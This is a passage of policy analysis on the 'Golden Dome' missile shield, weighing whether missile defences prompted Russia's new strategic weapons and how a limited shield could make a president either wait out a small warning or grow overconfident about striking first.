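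Golden Dome did not start this competition, as its defenders say, but earlier missile defences may have contributed to it. When Putin unveiled Avangard and Poseidon in 2018, he presented them as a response to America's 2002 withdrawal from the treaty limiting such defences. Karako points out that the shield will be limited, but this does not resolve the worry about a weakened retaliation.

Bingen's argument is stronger, and a limited shield has another possible benefit. A president who trusted it to stop five missiles could wait before responding to a warning that showed only five. An overconfident president might instead conclude that he could strike first and rely on the shield to stop any missiles that survived.
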